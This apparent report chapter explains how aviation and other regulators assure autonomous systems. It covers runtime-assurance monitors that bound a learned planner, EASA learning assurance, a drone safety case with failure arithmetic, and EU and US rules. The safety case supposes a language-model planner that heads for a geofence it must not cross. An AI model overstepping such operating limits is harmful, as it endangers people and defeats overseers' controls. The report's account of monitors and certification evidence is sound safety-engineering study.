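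In all five runs, one assumption of the safety theorem failed. Drones repeatedly had no safe move left, so the filter used the least bad one. Four of the runs were traffic jams in swarms of 150 or 300 drones. The fifth had only 34 drones but four times the usual noise. Some other methods of assigning positions made many drones wait in the same place, which caused more jams and deeper overlaps.

The filter also made the swarms take 14% to 23% longer to get into formation. An operator could reduce the risk of jams by flying fewer drones or spreading out the places where they wait, but a filter that is safe even in a jam remains an open problem.

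## What evidence do certification bodies ask for?

Aviation authorities ask manufacturers to trace each hazard to a requirement, each requirement to the design, and the design to a test. A proof about a gate can supply part of that evidence. The manufacturer must also show that the finished device matches the design and that the proof's assumptions will hold in service.

### How aircraft certification works

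The process starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers work out what would happen if each function failed or malfunctioned. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published in July 2024, lists five classes of failure: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and no safety effect. These correspond to design assurance levels A to E. For example, a function whose failure could crash an airliner is level A, and the reading lights are level E.

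The level determines how much evidence the manufacturer needs. DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, sets 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. The acceptable risk also depends on the aircraft. The FAA suggests that level D may be enough for a system that could make a small drone lose control, because society accepts more risk from small drones than from scheduled passenger flights.

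Suppose the inspection drone must never receive a command to fly above 120 metres. Engineers turn this into a detailed requirement ("if the requested altitude exceeds 120, send 120"), write a few lines of code for it, and test the code at 119, 120 and 121 metres. They also record which lines the tests ran. If a line never ran, either a requirement is missing or the line shouldn't be there.

Engineers can't trace a neural network's design back to its requirements. Nobody can derive thousands of weights from the sentence "detect the runway", or point to the weight that implements it. Measuring coverage doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. That test provides almost no evidence about how the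 network will handle the next image. Engineers also normally list the ways each part could fail, but the FAA warns that a network's abnormal behaviour may not be identifiable.

### What changes when the rules move onto a chip

Putting a rule on an FPGA changes which guidance applies, but the rule still needs evidence. DO-254, from 2000, covers complex airborne electronics, including FPGAs, and calls for much the same evidence trail as DO-178C. Engineers can make the same mistakes in a rule's VHDL as in software.

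Simple hardware needs much less documentation. DO-254 treats a device as simple if engineers can show, through tests and analysis, that it works correctly in all foreseeable conditions. A circuit that compares a 10-bit altitude with a fixed limit has 1,024 possible inputs, so a test can try them all. The coordination chip that Borghoff and colleagues propose might receive 76-bit tokens. At a billion tests a second, trying every possible token would take more than two million years, even ignoring the tokens already in memory, so the chip would almost certainly count as complex. At levels A and B, complex hardware needs additional verification methods, and formal proof is one option.

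Under DO-254, a manufacturer can either qualify a design tool, by collecting evidence that it is reliable, or check the tool's output independently. Thorough tests of the finished circuit against its requirements could therefore make up for the missing proof for RTLola's hardware compiler, but engineers would have to assess every later change and repeat the affected tests.

Putting the monitor on a separate chip makes it easier to argue that a fault in the planner can't disable it. If the two share a processor, the manufacturer needs evidence that the operating system isolates them from each other.

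### Certifying the boundary

One route to approval leaves the learned component unassured and certifies what contains it. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269, describes how to do this with runtime assurance. ASTM is a standards organisation, and it developed the practice mainly for drones. The part that nobody has assured, such as a learned planner, is the complex function. Four assured components surround it:

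- The input manager checks data before the other components use it.
- The safety monitor detects misbehaviour and selects a response.
- The switch determines whose commands take effect.
- The recovery function keeps the aircraft in a safe state.

A person may replace the complex function or the recovery function, as the pilot does in the F-16's ground collision system, one of the practice's worked examples.

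The assured components have to be as trustworthy as the function they protect. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explain in *ASTM F3269* that if the planner's function would need level A, the components that bound it need level A too. The practice therefore moves the hardest certification work to components that should be much smaller and simpler than the planner.

Wherever the complex function operates, a monitor must also be able to detect its misbehaviour, and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If the drone's monitor relies on satellite positions and one route passes under a steel bridge that blocks the signal, the manufacturer must add a monitor that works there or prohibit the route.

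In return, the manufacturer doesn't need the usual DO-178C or DO-254 documents for the planner. It could use a car part whose source code is unavailable, or update the planner after approval with less recertification. But F3269 doesn't cover how to integrate hardware and software, so a company that puts its monitor on an FPGA needs other guidance for that.

Authorities have helped develop this approach, but there is little public evidence that they have relied on it. One example in F3269, written by an FAA specialist, is an autopilot that keeps learning during flight. Assured components prevent it from making unsafe manoeuvres, and the pilot can disengage it as a second safeguard. In a German study of cargo drones, crossing a geofence ends the flight before the aircraft can reach a populated area. This would support the risk assessment that European authorities use for many drone operations,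 but the study tested feasibility and didn't lead to an approved service. Nobody seems to have published a case in which an authority approved an AI-controlled aircraft mainly because it followed F3269.

The FAA's roadmap treats runtime assurance for AI as a research topic and raises three questions:

1. Did the designers build the monitor's model correctly?
2. If the backup can guarantee safety, why isn't it the main system?
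3. How confident can anyone be that the backup really does guarantee safety?

The second question is easy to answer for the inspection drone, because a backup that can only brake and hover cannot inspect a pylon. The other two questions require evidence about braking, sensors and weather, because a proof about the switching rule only makes assumptions about them.

Approval in the United States is still case by case. In its *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026), the FAA describes adaptive autopilots as non-deterministic and new to small aeroplanes, and tells manufacturers to coordinate each proposal with the agency while it drafts a policy. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Ensuring Dependability of Software Used in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) offers a lighter process for lower-risk drones when conventional assurance may require more than the risk justifies.

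### Building evidence about the learned part

The other route is to collect evidence about the learned component itself, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls learning assurance. The manufacturer must define where the system will operate, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and verify the trained model. It must also show that the model's behaviour did not change when engineers moved it from the training computers to the aircraft.

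One of EASA's objectives calls for a measurable bound on how badly a model could perform on new data. In the simplest case, engineers test a fixed model on n independent examples that they didn't use in training. If it gets a share e of them wrong, then with 95% confidence its true error rate is at most

e + √(ln 20 / 2n).

Suppose a runway detector makes mistakes on 2% of 10,000 test images. The second term of the bound is about 1.2%, so the true error rate is at most about 3.2%. This holds only if the test images are a fair sample of what the camera will see. If they include no runways in snow, the bound doesn't apply to snowy conditions. To show an error rate below one in a million with the same confidence, the detector would need to process about three million images without a mistake.

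This may help explain why authorities are starting with less critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only applications whose learned parts are below levels A and B, are trained only on labelled examples, and finish training before the system enters service. A manufacturer can't claim a lower level merely because the network is one part of a larger system.

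EASA also classifies AI by how much the human does, as it told a conference of aviation authorities in September (EASA, 2026). Level 0 covers background analysis with no link to decisions. Level 1 systems assist people. Level 2 systems make decisions or act automatically while cooperating with people who oversee them. Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because the person needs a workable role with suitable alerts and training.

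EASA's first proposed AI rules, from November 2025, cover systems that assist or cooperate with people. The comment period closed in March, and EASA had not responded to the comments by September, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance that extends to Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts.

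SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe are writing a joint standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. According to their presentation of the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue is limited to supervised learning on models that don't change in service, at level C or below. Level C corresponds to a major failure, so a manufacturer couldn't use the standard for a network whose mistakes could be hazardous or catastrophic. The draft covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic control, but leaves out information security and human factors.

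The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's WG-114 page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027.

The FAA is learning from individual projects before it writes general rules. In its roadmap, it gives priority to "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, over "learning" AI, which continues to change. It estimated in 2024 that agreed methods for highly critical uses might be possible in three to five years. It also planned draft policies for late 2024 and position papers for early 2026. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts, but the FAA may have issued some earlier.

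| | Autonomy | Learning | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's rules and guidance | Levels 1 and 2 in the proposed rules, Level 3 in draft guidance | Mainly supervised at first; draft guidance adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Comments closed in March 2026 on the rules and August 2026 on the guidance |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | With or without a crew, but only up to assurance level C | Supervised, with no changes in service | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |
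| FAA's roadmap | No separate autonomy levels; starts with less critical functions | Fixed models first, adaptive ones later | Strategy from July 2024; approval case by case |

A language-model agent doesn't fit the first issue of the joint standard because its model learns mostly by predicting the next token in unlabelled text, and developers often train it further with reinforcement learning. Anyone who wanted to put such an agent in control of an aircraft today would probably have to rely on the boundary.

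### A safety case for a bounded drone

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. It is useful for a bounded agent because it connects the proofs, the tests and the operating limits. For the inspection drone, suppose the main claim is that at approved sites it crosses the outer fence on fewer than one flight in 10,000. The argument might rest on four supporting claims:

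| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every motor command passes through the switch | Wiring inspection, and attempts to send commands by every other route | A maintenance port that someone leaves open |
| The monitor acts early enough | At 12 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 3 m/s², the drone needs 26.4 metres; the monitored fence is 30 metres inside the outer one | A strong tailwind or a heavy load |
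| The recovery function stops the drone | Flight tests | Tests only in calm weather |
| No single fault can both send the drone towards the fence and disable the recovery function | Separate processors and power supplies | A position sensor that both use |

How many flight tests are enough? Suppose the planner heads for the fence on one flight in 50. The recovery function can then fail at most once in 200 attempts, because

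1/50 × 1/200 = 1/10,000.

About 600 representative tests without a failure would support that figure with 95% confidence. The figure of one in 50 needs evidence too.

Suppose the company then installs a new language model that heads for the fence on one flight in five. The same boundary now supports a limit of only one crossing in 1,000 flights, ten times worse than the claim, although the assured components have not changed. The easier updates that F3269 is meant to allow are therefore safest when the safety argument does not depend on the planner's past behaviour. If the company assumed that the planner would head for the fence once on every flight, the recovery function would have to fail at most once in 10,000 attempts to meet the claim. Showing this by testing alone would take about 30,000 flights without a failure.

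A well-organised argument can also give false confidence. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was already safe. The last column of the table is there to prevent this, since an assessor should look for evidence against each claim as well as for it.

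### Standards for roads and factories

Standards outside aviation vary in how they treat limits around an AI system. UL 4600, which applies to products that operate without human supervision, is built around a safety case. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is closest to bounded autonomy because it treats conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment as a separate category. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements.

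| | Scope | External safety limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | Monitors and redundancy can reduce risk, but the AI component still needs its own evidence | Published in December 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, especially driverless vehicles | Prescribes no particular design; the safety case must justify any limit it relies on | Third edition, 2023 |
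| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and safety functions in any industry | Covers non-AI safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment | Published in January 2024, as guidance without requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | The same subject, in several parts | Intended to add requirements | Still in development in 2025 |

ISO/PAS 8800 works alongside two older road vehicle standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but isn't good enough, such as a camera that can't detect a pedestrian in low sun. A learned model's errors often fall under ISO 21448, because nothing has broken.

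### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, and acting on its own does not by itself make an AI agent high-risk. High-risk systems include AI for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and the safety of water or electricity supplies, and AI in certain products that need an independent safety assessment under other EU laws. An assistant that rejected job applicants would be high-risk, but one that answered a company's email usually would not.

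A high-risk system must automatically record events throughout its life, and both its provider and the organisation that uses it must keep the logs they control for at least six months. People who oversee the system must be able to override its output and stop it safely. The system must also withstand errors, faults and attacks, and the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. A gate or a separate stop mechanism could help meet these duties, but the Act doesn't require separate hardware or a formal proof.

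The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month. The Act leaves aviation to its own regulator, EASA, which presents its proposed rules as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes much closer to requiring bounded autonomy. A machine whose control system has "self-evolving" behaviour or some autonomy must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. For software-based safety systems, the machine must also be able to record data about safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must arrange for that data to be kept for a year.

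The regulation also requires an independent assessment when a self-evolving machine-learning system performs a safety function. A factory robot with a learned planner and a conventional safety controller would seem to avoid this requirement, because the planner doesn't perform a safety function. That gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep learned components out of their safety functions. The regulation doesn't make clear whether "self-evolving" covers a model that stays fixed after training, which could matter a great deal for language models.

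### What US standards for agents require

US standards work specifically on AI agents has so far been voluntary. In early 2026, the standards agency NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative for secure agents that can work with other systems. In a related project, NIST is studying how organisations can identify agents, limit what they may access and trace their actions, which are the same problems that gates and signed receipts address. But NIST generally can't compel private companies to follow its guidance, which becomes binding only if a law, regulator or contract requires it.

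### Has anyone certified a language model for a safety-critical job?

No authority seems to have certified a system in which a language model performs a safety-critical function. The closest well-documented case in aviation is a much smaller neural network that Collins Aerospace used in place of a slower calculation to recommend efficient cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose this function as a trial because it is much less critical (only level D) and the pilot always makes the decision.

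Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its intended operating conditions, its training data and its test results. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing regulations and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. The agreement settles how a manufacturer can show compliance, but it doesn't certify a network to fly an aircraft.

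Newer cockpit tools also leave the decision to the pilot. One of the ten finalists in a competition EASA held in September 2026 helps crews organise information and compare options, but its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, stresses that the pilot still makes the decisions.

A manufacturer could still try to certify an aircraft in which a language model plans the route and assured components enforce the limits. The certificate would then rest on the evidence for those components and would not show that the model's judgement is sound. Even without a certificate, language models may be in use in machines that could hurt people. In the United States, for example, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, so a learned driving system can reach the road without the kind of approval that an aircraft needs.
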